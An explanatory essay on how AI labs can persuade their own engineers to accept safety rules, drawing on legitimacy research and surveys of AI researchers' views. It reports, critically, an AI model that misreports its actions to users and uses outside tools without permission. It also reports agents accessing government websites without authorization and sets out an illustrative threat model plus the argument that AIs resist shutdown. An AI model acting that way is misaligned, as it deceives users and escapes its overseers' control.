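# How AI labs can win their own engineers' acceptance of safety reasoning

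## What a safety rationale is and why engineers' acceptance matters

AI labs, the companies that build advanced AI models, set safety rules for their own work, such as tests a model must pass before release, limits on who may use it, and delays while a team repairs a fault. Their technical staff carry out these rules. These are the engineers and researchers who train, test and ship the models, whether or not they work on safety. A lab's safety rationale is the set of reasons it normally gives them for the rules. Staff do not always believe these reasons, and they do a good deal of safety work without a manager watching.

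On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had been aiming for an October launch and that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without human help. But researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that Astra was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was less honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

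Suppose an engineer on the launch team asks why the release is off. One answer is that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as OpenAI put it in a statement quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Nobody can check that or usefully disagree with it. Jain's fuller answer is much better because it names two behaviours and a point of comparison, which an engineer with access to the test results can check.

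The answer would be better still with a threat model, which is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. For example, a user might give a model like Astra a long task and access to a company's systems. The model meets an obstacle and gets around it with a tool the user never approved. Its closing report leaves this out, so the user has no reason to look. This illustration is not OpenAI's own, but unlike a list of the two faults, it shows that the overreach does the damage and the false report hides it. According to Beaumont, OpenAI had just disclosed real cases of overreach, in which AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some instances by accessing government websites without authorization.

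Labs try to settle some of these questions before a launch date is near. A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy on which safeguards a model's capabilities call for. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the policy requires more safeguards or a decision. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes an August slowdown over what a model could do, which is the kind of concern thresholds usually address. But in September Jain described faults of conduct, which a threshold that measures only ability could miss.

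Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions and habits that shape how an organisation treats danger. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) warns against thinking of it as something to install, as engineers tend to do. The paper argues that a culture can make certain actions possible and respectable, such as a junior person overruling a senior one, but people still have to take them. It adds that being allowed to raise a concern doesn't mean the concern will decide the outcome. That depends on whether the organisation agreed beforehand to treat that kind of concern as decisive. At OpenAI in September, the researchers' concerns did stop the release.

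### Three ways of accepting a rule

A safety rationale has to earn legitimacy. The sociologist Mark Suchman defined legitimacy as a general sense that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs of some group, and most later researchers follow his definition. Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016) point out in *Organizational Legitimacy* that people judge practices, routines and managers in the same way, so the idea also applies to how a lab's employees judge its rules. Internal legitimacy here means the belief among staff that a rule and the reasons for it are justified, so that they would follow it unwatched.

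*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes pragmatic legitimacy, which rests on self-interest, from moral and cognitive legitimacy. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a model trained for long-running tasks failed during internal use in ways that existing tests had missed. The company paused access. Before restoring it, the company added monitoring of the model's whole course of action and gave users more visibility and control. Engineers who let such a model work on their own code have a self-interested reason to welcome these safeguards.

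A rule has moral legitimacy when people judge it to be right. An engineer whose launch is delayed might gain nothing from the delay and still accept it because they believe a company should not sell people a model that misreports what it has done for them.

A rule has cognitive legitimacy when it makes sense to people, who may even take it for granted. When OpenAI postponed a model with downloadable weights in July 2025, its researcher Aidan Clark explained, "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). That argument requires no theory of AI risk. Engineers are used to shipping a product, finding the fault and withdrawing the bad version, but a lab cannot withdraw a model's weights once strangers hold copies.

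The three types overlap in practice, and Deephouse and colleagues caution researchers against treating them as strictly separate. The Astra decision could appeal to an engineer on all three grounds at once. A distinction they take from earlier work by one of them, Leigh Plunkett Tost, is more useful for a lab. Most of the time, people accept an arrangement passively, based on the cues around them, until some event prompts them to evaluate it. Few engineers regularly question why their company requires code review, but a cancelled launch will lead them to read closely a rationale that nobody had examined for a year.

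### Obeying a rule and accepting it

A team can hold back a release because an executive ordered it, even if they think the order is silly. The psychologist Tom Tyler and the management researcher Steven Blader studied whether such disagreement matters in ordinary workplaces. In *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, Tyler (2005) distinguishes compliance, which is how often people follow rules across all situations, from voluntary deference, which is whether they follow them when nobody would find out. Tyler then compares two ways of securing both. Command and control relies on surveillance, rewards and punishments, while self-regulation relies on employees' belief that those in charge are entitled to set the rules and that the company's values match theirs.

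Blader and Tyler describe their two tests of these approaches in an article for NYU Stern. In the first, 540 employees in one division of a multinational bank filled in confidential questionnaires. To measure deference, the researchers asked how often people followed policies when "no one will know whether you did or not". They also asked how closely supervisors watched and how much getting caught would hurt. Legitimacy and shared values had the stronger influence on rule-following. The second study covered 4,430 employees from many organisations and 831 supervisors, according to the Institute for PR's *Employee Rule Adherence*. Self-regulation again worked better than command and control for deference and for avoiding outright rule-breaking, but command and control did better for plain compliance, which the researchers had not predicted.

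That exception is perhaps the most instructive result, because it suggests that monitoring people works only on behavior that can be observed.

Both studies are surveys, so they cannot rule out that people who already follow rules come to think well of the rule-makers. Blader and Tyler collected supervisors' ratings to guard against flattering self-reports, but supervisors can hardly rate what employees do unobserved. One of the statements they used to measure legitimacy was "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified". Agreeing with that shows respect for authority, which is different from being persuaded by reasons. AI researchers may well have less respect for authority than bank staff with an average of 13 years at the firm.

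Still, the case against relying on sanctions alone rests on more than one survey item. Tyler cites an estimate that workplace incentives account for only about ten percent of the variation in employees' behaviour. Surveillance costs money, shows staff that the company distrusts them, and gives anyone who breaks a rule a motive to hide it. Tyler grants that surveillance can work if a company spends enough on it.

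According to Tyler, acceptance comes mainly from fair procedure. Employees ask whether they had a say, whether the decision rested on objective information, whether managers apply the rule consistently, and whether those managers treat people with respect. Employees can think a process was fair and still dislike the result, so an engineer may accept a delay that they would have voted against. But Tyler assumes that leaders want the rules followed. If senior managers do not support the rules themselves, employees are likely to notice and lose their commitment to following them.

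### What managers cannot see

The distinction between compliance and deference would matter less if supervisors could see every step of the work. *Armed and Dangerous*, a study of rule-following among police and soldiers, describes command structures as heavily dependent on surveillance and supervision. Supervisors can observe much less of the work in model development.

Lab rules can require an engineer to test whether a new model can help with a cyberattack before it is released. They can't fix in advance how many more approaches the engineer tries after the first ones fail, or whether the engineer stays late to investigate an odd result. An engineer who thinks the test is just for show can run it, record a low score and go home. The manager then sees the same score that a determined engineer would have got from a harmless model, so the lab has learned almost nothing even though nobody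 broke a rule.

In July, OpenAI's internal use of the long-running model revealed failures that its existing tests had missed. A lab in that position depends on people noticing problems that no checklist covers and thinking them worth reporting.

### Builders as an audience

Engineers are a different audience from the customers, legislators and newspapers to whom labs also explain their safety policies, so text written for those readers may not suit them. Engineers know the system, often see evidence of a fault before anyone outside does, and can check the lab's claims. If a lab tells its engineers that a model is more deceptive than its predecessor, they can ask the colleague who ran the comparison how it was done. This makes a sound rationale easier to defend inside a lab than outside it, and a padded one harder to defend.

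Delay also affects the engineers building a model more than it affects a reader, because they lose their planned launch and probably still have to meet their next deadline. Kroll and colleagues describe how high-tech workplaces under schedule pressure make up lost time by cutting into safety margins. The people a lab most needs to persuade therefore have the most immediate reason to resist.

Engineers can also leave. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios in October 2026, reported that top researchers had "enormous leverage over their employers". They have this leverage because labs need highly specialised people to build better models, and the best are in very short supply. Competition to hire them in 2025 drove pay for the most elite into the hundreds of millions of dollars. These researchers also have wide freedom to share their views online. An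 OpenAI investor told Axios that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep such people.

Researchers and other employees told Axios that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers at Anthropic complicated that company's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

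It is harder to say how much of this the researchers caused. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's positions to what it was seeing in its own technology, and Curi's sources add that executives were also adapting to a political backlash and to scrutiny of safety incidents. OpenAI's dismissal of three employees that same week suggested that the researchers' leverage also has limits, and only a small elite has such leverage. An engineer who maintains a data pipeline cannot bargain like that and may comply without saying anything, which a lab could mistake for agreement.

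### Two opposite complaints

Staff reject safety rationales for different reasons, and some do so because they think the lab exaggerates the risk. Kroll and colleagues, one of whom works at Google Research, give a considered version of this view. They reject talk of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects) where it concerns hypothetical future inventions and draws attention away from how real systems go wrong. They still consider AI unsafe, and their examples include a healthcare model that systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients. An engineer who agrees with them may want the lab to do more safety work, but on the failures of real systems.

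Other staff think the company understates the risk. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources in November 2026, who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. The sources are a selection and not a survey, so they show that the complaint exists inside both labs, but not how common it is.

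Six days later, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) put the delay at six weeks and reported a warning from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that it could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory. An engineer who thinks the danger is overblown will want to know what harm those six weeks prevent, while a colleague who thinks the model should never be released will want to know why the company has mentioned January at all. Better evidence of the danger might persuade the first engineer but not the colleague, who already believes in the danger and doubts that the company will act on it.

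## Finding out what technical staff believe about AI risk

A lab that wants to persuade both kinds of engineer needs to know how many of each it employs. It can't judge this from complaints, because people with strong views complain the most, and their complaints don't show what everyone else believes. The obvious way to find out is a survey. Researchers have run several large surveys of the AI field, but the two best known produced opposite headlines, and neither covers the staff of a particular lab.

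### What worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a survey they ran from University College London (UCL) in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random from 165,226 who had posted AI papers to a preprint site since 2020, and received 4,260 usable responses.

The survey included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems act in line with human values and stay under human control. More people named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and job losses (7%), though no single worry dominated. Overall, 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

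The percentages depend on how the team sorted the answers. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories, which the team then refined to 51. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes doing most of the sorting by hand and acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the result. Karanam also says the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. One respondent wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as a person at most things) was approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety". The team filed that answer under a general "safety" heading and the "eventual disempowerment of humans" under another, which held 1% of answers. Existential risk, alignment and disempowerment together still account for about 8% of answers at most.

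The popular answers are not very precise either. Karanam notes that many people wrote about misuse but few said what kind. An engineer worried about "misuse" could mean bioweapons or cheating at school, and a lab would need quite different arguments for each.

Most of these people do not work at AI companies, since 77% worked in universities or research organisations and the other 23% worked in industry or the public sector. Respondents from firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI, and to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). According to Karanam, though, the share naming existential risk was about the same in industry as in academia. Two thirds of respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects in the world, which should encourage a lab.

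### How likely researchers think extinction is

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Among other things, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% on most versions of this question and 10% on one. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

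One survey suggests that hardly any AI researchers are worried about extinction, and the other that half of them put its chance at 5% or more. Both can be right, because the surveys asked different questions. An engineer might think that AI-made disinformation is already doing harm and will almost certainly get worse, and also put the chance of extinction at 5%. If asked for one main worry, this engineer would name disinformation and be among the 97% who did not name existential risk, but would still give the median answer of 5% when asked for the probability of extinction. The same engineer might also say, without contradicting either answer, that AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

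Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still worry more about fake videos because that harm has already begun, or because they can do something about it. Or they might not really believe their own estimate. Neither survey can distinguish between these explanations, and a lab would have to respond differently to each.

The results differ less than the headlines suggest. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Bao, Calice and Brossard found the same mixture in a 2025 study of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. When they grouped people by perceived risks and benefits, the largest group of scientists, at 41%, saw both as high, compared with only 21% of the public. A lab that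 asks its engineers whether they are optimists or pessimists about AI will therefore get uninformative answers from many of them.

### The dispute over method

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. They think it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey, AI Impacts, focuses on existential risk.

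Other researchers had made similar complaints in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part after reading the questions, objecting that some told respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. In other words, the question had no threat model, and an engineer could make the same complaint about a lab's safety rationale.

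Katja Grace, who led the survey, defends it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have joined to warn about AI. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few people quit in disgust when extinction came up. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer as everyone else, 5%.

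I think this last point is a good reply to the charge of bias, since people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to join a survey to campaign about it. But it strengthens van Erven's complaint, because if people who have never thought about a question give the same number as people who have, the number may not reflect much thought by anyone. Grace concedes that researchers' predictions are unreliable and shift with the wording of the question. In the 2023 survey, respondents who were asked when machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task put that date 17 years away. Those who were asked for probabilities for set years put it 34 years away.

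Grace's modest case for asking anyway is that the answers refute the claim that nobody who works in AI takes extinction seriously. Grace is right, and a lab can cite the answers to an engineer who makes that claim, but they don't show that the risk is 5%.

AI Impacts criticizes the UCL survey because the UCL team does not appear to report any effort to reduce or measure the bias that arises when some kinds of people answer less often than others. It also says that the team apparently dropped 20% of completed responses and had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for AI Impacts' own survey. The UCL team (O'Donovan and colleagues) reports a rate of 7.6%, but that counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Of those invited, 5.3% finished (5,318 people) and 4.3% gave usable responses (4,260). The team kept only completed responses from people who had ticked a consent box, which may explain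 why it dropped the other 20%.

The comparison with 15% isn't quite fair, though, because that figure counts everyone who entered any answer. It is fairer to compare the shares who started each survey (7.6% against 15%) and the shares who finished (5.3% against 14%). AI Impacts had a much higher rate on both measures, but about six in seven of the researchers it invited still did not finish its survey.

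We know a little about which researchers surveys miss. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 AI researchers in 2019 and found that 68% wanted the field to give safety more priority. Respondents were more likely to be academics than those who didn't answer. The team also warned that sampling authors from top conferences may miss industry researchers who work on products, the people a lab most wants to hear from.

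### Newer evidence

Both of the big surveys are now old, and opinion in this field can change quickly. Grace and colleagues report that the date by which researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. It had moved by only one year in the previous six. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not published the results as of October 2025.

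The most useful recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey from May and June 2026. The institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. This is a lower bar than extinction, so we can't compare the answers directly with the older ones. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

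Two engineers may disagree about how dangerous AI is because they disagree about how fast it will advance. A lab could spend months arguing with a sceptic about how an AI system might escape control, when the sceptic actually thinks nobody will build such a system for decades.

However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that the panel includes policy researchers and economists as well as AI scientists and industry leaders, so it is not a sample of people who build AI.

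### What lab staff have said

Anthropic surveyed its own staff and published the results in October 2026 as *The AI expectations gap*. Of the employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. These figures measure expectations about AI's capabilities, so they don't show whether staff think AI is dangerous or find Anthropic's safety rationale convincing.

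People who expect powerful AI may not favour caution. In the UCL survey, researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), but they were also much more likely to say that AI should advance as quickly as possible.

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, comes closer to the question of risk. In it, employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter eventually gathered more than 1,100 signatures.

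A signature count like this shows the minimum number of employees who were willing to support the request. It doesn't measure average opinion, because employees had no way to sign against the letter. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed with it, disliked one sentence, never seen it, or worried about their jobs. Some may not feel free to speak at all. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported that employees at Google DeepMind in London were growing frustrated with legally binding limits on what they could say in public. A rising count may only mean that more people have heard of the letter.

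Signing is also weak evidence of what engineers think of their own lab's rules. They might sign because they think their employer is reckless, or because they think it is careful and its competitors are not.

Some surveys are worse than no survey. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll by Movchan Agency in which 82% of "AI workers" had kept quiet about safety concerns in internal meetings. A lab would have a serious problem if this were true of its engineers, but the question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so a person who had once let an inflated sales claim pass would count towards the 82%. The summary at the top of the article also omits how many people answered, how the agency found them, and what it meant by "AI worker", which could cover both people who train frontier models and people who sell chatbots.

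By comparison, Fortune (2026) reported a Gallup survey of American workers that used a random sample from a standing panel. Gallup questioned 23,717 employed adults between 4 and 19 February 2026 and gave a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points. Anyone who repeats Movchan's 82% should give the same information about it, especially a lab addressing engineers, who will ask.

### What a lab should ask its own staff

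A lab has a big advantage over all these researchers, because it has a complete list of the people it wants to hear from. It can also ask about actual rules. Suppose it wants to know what staff think of a rule that every new model must pass a test for help with cyberattacks before release. It could ask:

- What one thing most worries you about the models you work on?
- How likely is it that, within two years, somebody with no special training uses one of our models to shut down a hospital's computers?
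- What reason has the company given for the cyberattack test?
- Does that reason overstate the danger, understate it, or get it about right?
- What result would change your mind?

The open question should come first, because the later ones could suggest answers to it. The probability question specifies a harm, how it would come about and by when, which meets van Erven's objection. The lab would be wise to give random halves of the staff different wordings, as Grace and colleagues did, to see whether the wording changes the answers. It should also ask how soon people expect much more capable models, to separate disagreement about speed from disagreement about danger.

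Asking staff to state the lab's safety rationale shows whether they have rejected it or never heard it, though the question can sound like an exam. It may also help to ask how familiar they are with safety research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field's survey of 111 experts, found that the least familiar were also the least concerned.

The most important distinction is whether engineers think the lab's reason overstates or understates the danger. If the survey only asked "Do you find the reason convincing?", engineers who think the danger is hype and engineers who think the test is far too weak would both answer no, and the lab would count together two groups who want opposite things. A safety climate survey wouldn't separate them either, because it measures how much staff think the organisation values safety in practice. An engineer could be sure that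 managers value safety and still think their reasons are bad.

### Getting honest answers

People don't always give their real opinion in a survey. Levin (2026), in *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, studied a consulting firm where employees filled in a short survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI interviewer. In 20% to 41% of sessions, depending on what counts as a favourable rating, a person rated something favourably and then voiced a substantive concern about it. The study covered 44 interviews at one firm, so AI labs shouldn't expect the same percentages, but it is a good reason to follow surveys with conversations. Even in the interviews, employees softened what they said, and the amount of softening varied with how legitimate they thought the listening exercise was.

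Engineers may be especially reluctant to admit that they worry about AI. The writer Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview about Silicon Valley's culture, describes "doomer" as the lowest-status label there. At a lab whose founders talk constantly about catastrophe, engineers may instead be embarrassed to say that the danger is exaggerated. A lab should assume that some of its staff are hiding each of these views.

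Anonymity has to be real, and engineers know better than most employees how easily a login or a server record can identify them. A useful model is the survey of people at AI companies run by AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees. It makes every question optional, records no IP addresses, and stores any contact details separately from the answers. A lab could go further and have an outside body hold the raw responses, so that managers see only totals. Written answers need extra care, because colleagues may recognise a person's style or the incident they describe.

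Anonymity conflicts with the need to break results down by role. Suppose 400 people answer a survey and 100 of them, or 25%, find the rationale unconvincing. If 120 of the 400 work on safety and only 12 of those are unconvinced, the rate is 10% among safety staff and 31% (88 of 280) among the people who train and ship the models. A lab that published only the overall rate would miss this difference.

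Breaking the results down by team can identify people, since everybody in a team of six can guess who gave the one hostile answer. The lab should set a minimum group size, say ten responses, and merge any smaller groups. It should also check that nobody can work out a hidden group's result by subtracting the published groups from the total.

### What silence can hide

Now suppose the lab had invited 1,000 people to get those 400 answers. It could then report that a quarter of respondents find the rationale unconvincing, but not that a quarter of staff do, because 600 of the people invited didn't answer.

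If every one of the 600 is convinced, then only the original 100 are unconvinced, which is 10% of the staff. If none of them is convinced, the number is 700, or 70%. The true share could be anywhere in between. In general, if q is the unconvinced share of the silent group,

true share = 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × q.

The survey doesn't measure what share of the staff who didn't respond are unconvinced. If that share is 25%, the same as among respondents, the announcement is correct. If non-respondents are twice as likely to be unconvinced, the true share across all staff is 40%.

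The usual margin of error, about four percentage points for 400 responses, doesn't apply here because it assumes a random sample of the staff, and these respondents chose whether to answer. Reporting a result as "25%, plus or minus 4" would therefore be misleading. The respondents might be the engineers who care most about safety, or the ones who are angriest about a delay. People who think the survey is for show have a good reason to ignore it.

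A higher response rate narrows the range of possible values for the share of all staff who are unconvinced. If 800 of 1,000 staff answer and a quarter of those 800 are unconvinced, the true share is between 20% and 40%. So it is worth giving people time to answer during working hours, sending reminders and keeping the survey short.

The lab can also have some of the silent group interviewed. The outside body can keep a list of who has responded, separate from the answers, and pick 60 of the 600 at random for a short confidential interview. If all 60 agree to be interviewed and 30 are unconvinced, the best estimate of q is 50%, and the best estimate for the whole staff is 40%. Because 60 is a small sample, the plausible range for the staff is still wide, at roughly 32% to 48%. But it is much narrower than 10% to 70%, and it shows that the announced figure of 25% was too low.

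## Working out why engineers find safety arguments vague

Suppose a lab's survey shows that 40% of its staff are unconvinced by the reason for its cyberattack test, and that most of them call the reason "vague". The lab still doesn't know what to do, because engineers could mean at least five things by that word:

- Unfamiliarity: they have never come across the research behind the test.
- A missing mechanism or test: they can't see how a model that explains a hacking technique leads to a hospital losing its computers, or what result would show that it doesn't.
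- Low standing of the speaker: the memo came from somebody who has never trained a model, so they stopped reading.
- Self-interest: the test delays their launch, and any reason for a delay looks thin to them.
- Considered disagreement: they understand the argument and think it is wrong.

A course might help engineers who don't know the research, but those who have read and rejected it would probably resent one. Staff who think the lab understates the danger may also complain of vagueness, but they mean that the lab has avoided saying what it would do if the test went badly. Almost all the research on this question is about why people worry too little, so it is less useful for understanding these staff.

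### What researchers disliked in 2022

Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a small pilot study in 2022 to find out which introductions to AI safety appeal to machine learning researchers. They drew names at random from authors at three leading conferences. The 28 who took part rated essays and talks from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them, agreed with them, and found them informative.

These researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. Jacob Steinhardt's essay series *More is Different for AI* (2022) ranked first, and a lecture by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked last. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and complained about philosophical arguments, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Their dislike of talk about extinction fits the University College London survey, in which few researchers named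 extinction as their main worry. Gates noted that some of the least popular pieces are favourites among people who already worry about AI. A lab that lets its safety team choose the reading list therefore risks giving engineers pieces they dislike.

But readers can like a piece without changing their minds. One reader of the study objected that Steinhardt's essays say little about AI risk, mostly in part of the last one. The essays' main claim, that AI systems change in kind as they grow, is much less controversial than claims about AI risk. The reader suggested that an article with nothing about AI risk could have received the highest ratings.

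The objection weakens the result but doesn't overturn it, because a talk by Gates that deals with alignment and existential risk throughout came second. But this audience may have liked the talk because it reports what other AI researchers think, and the respondents probably knew that Gates was running the survey. A lab that tests a safety memo by asking engineers whether they like it could easily choose the draft that leaves out the danger.

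Earlier in 2022, Gates had interviewed 97 machine learning researchers and put two arguments to them: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. In each case, 55 of the 97 accepted the argument at some point in the interview. Many of the others gave reasons for rejecting it, for example that testing would catch the problem before release, or that nobody would design a system's objective that way. Researchers who had already heard of AI alignment were only a little more likely to accept the argument about designers' intentions.

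Gates wrote to most of them again five or six months later, and 82 replied. About half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 12 had done anything new at work because of it.

Hobbhahn (2022), in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, describes between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with doctoral students. Even those who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed what they worked on. People were less likely to take Hobbhahn seriously when the conversation opened with human extinction, and showed more interest when it opened with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of telling what happens inside a large model. These are one advocate's recollections, and Hobbhahn admits that the later conversations may have gone better just because the pitch had improved.

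All of this evidence dates from 2022, when engineers had to imagine most of what a dangerous AI agent would look like. They probably still prefer evidence to speculation, but labs now have far more evidence to show them, such as the cases of overreach that OpenAI has disclosed.

### Engineering and philosophy

Steinhardt describes two ways of thinking about the risks of AI. People who take the engineering approach start from past and present systems and look for faults that are already serious, or that are minor now but will probably get worse. People who take the philosophy approach start from very advanced systems that nobody has built, and use thought experiments to work out how they might behave. A famous one is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into them.

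The engineering and philosophy camps both think that systems with the wrong objectives are a growing problem, but the engineering camp would cite Facebook's recommendation system, while the philosophy camp would cite a general argument about goals. In Steinhardt's experience, committed engineers find the philosophy confused and ungrounded, and committed philosophers think most of the engineering has little to do with long-term safety.

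Steinhardt came to think that neither approach is enough alone. AI systems have repeatedly gained new abilities as they grew, so some future failures won't show up in any system engineers can examine today, and they may arrive too quickly for anyone to wait and see. But engineers can learn more about future systems from experiments on current ones than the philosophers tend to assume. In a reply to a reader of *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, another essay in the series, Steinhardt guessed that the field's default is 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and argued for something closer to half and half.

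A lab could justify monitoring its own AI agents by describing an agent that used a tool without permission last month, or by arguing that any sufficiently capable agent will have reasons to evade its supervisors. An engineer who calls the second argument vague may be pointing out, correctly, that it isn't about a system anyone can inspect, and clearer wording won't change that.

### Does scepticism come from ignorance?

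People who work on AI safety often suspect that sceptics just haven't read the arguments. Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, is the most direct test of this idea. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about two thirds from academics and 16% from people in industry. Ten responses came from safety researchers, most of whom belonged to the fellowship programme that supported the study.

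Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field had condensed from the objections in 42 of Gates's interviews. The answers tended to fall into two clusters. People with a "controllable tool" view thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People with an "uncontrollable agent" view thought that advanced AIs would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

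The clusters are less distinct than their names suggest. Before the reading test, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. An engineer can sensibly think both that a danger deserves attention and that their colleagues exaggerate it.

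Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from safety research, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue some of the same intermediate goals whatever their final goals are. An AI whose job is to keep a website running can't do it if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to avoid being turned off, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. The same reasoning applies to an AI whose job is to cure a disease or sell shoes.

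In the paper's results, 21% of experts knew instrumental convergence well or knew a fair amount about it, about 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of the idea, which is too low because those who knew a little had heard of it too.

People who knew these ideas were somewhat less sceptical. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, and suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

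"Some" is fair, but "strong" isn't. The largest correlation between familiarity with a safety idea and any of the main beliefs was −0.30, between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that we can always turn AIs off. Squaring that shows that differences in familiarity account for about 9% of the variation in that belief. The figure is about 5% for the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Familiarity had almost no relationship with the belief that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.09. The paper also overstates statistical significance, marking a correlation of 0.22 as significant at the 1% level when its own appendix gives p = 0.047 for a correlation of that size.

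The ten safety researchers make even these correlations hard to interpret. If knowledge and worry were unrelated among a hundred engineers, adding ten people from a safety fellowship who know all the terms and are very worried would still produce a correlation across the whole group. A test of the ignorance explanation should therefore leave out the safety researchers.

People who worry about AI might also learn more about it, since they have more reason to read about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was about 50%. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave a mean estimate of 16% on a similar question. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart,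 but worried people were probably keener to attend.

Field's data also show that people who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly advanced statistical tool, tended to agree more that AGI is too far away to worry about. The correlation was 0.28, nearly as large as the strongest one for safety ideas, which weakens the case for explaining scepticism by ignorance. We can't conclude from the safety correlations that sceptics would worry more if they knew more about safety, any more than we can conclude from this one that worriers would calm down if they knew more about machine learning.

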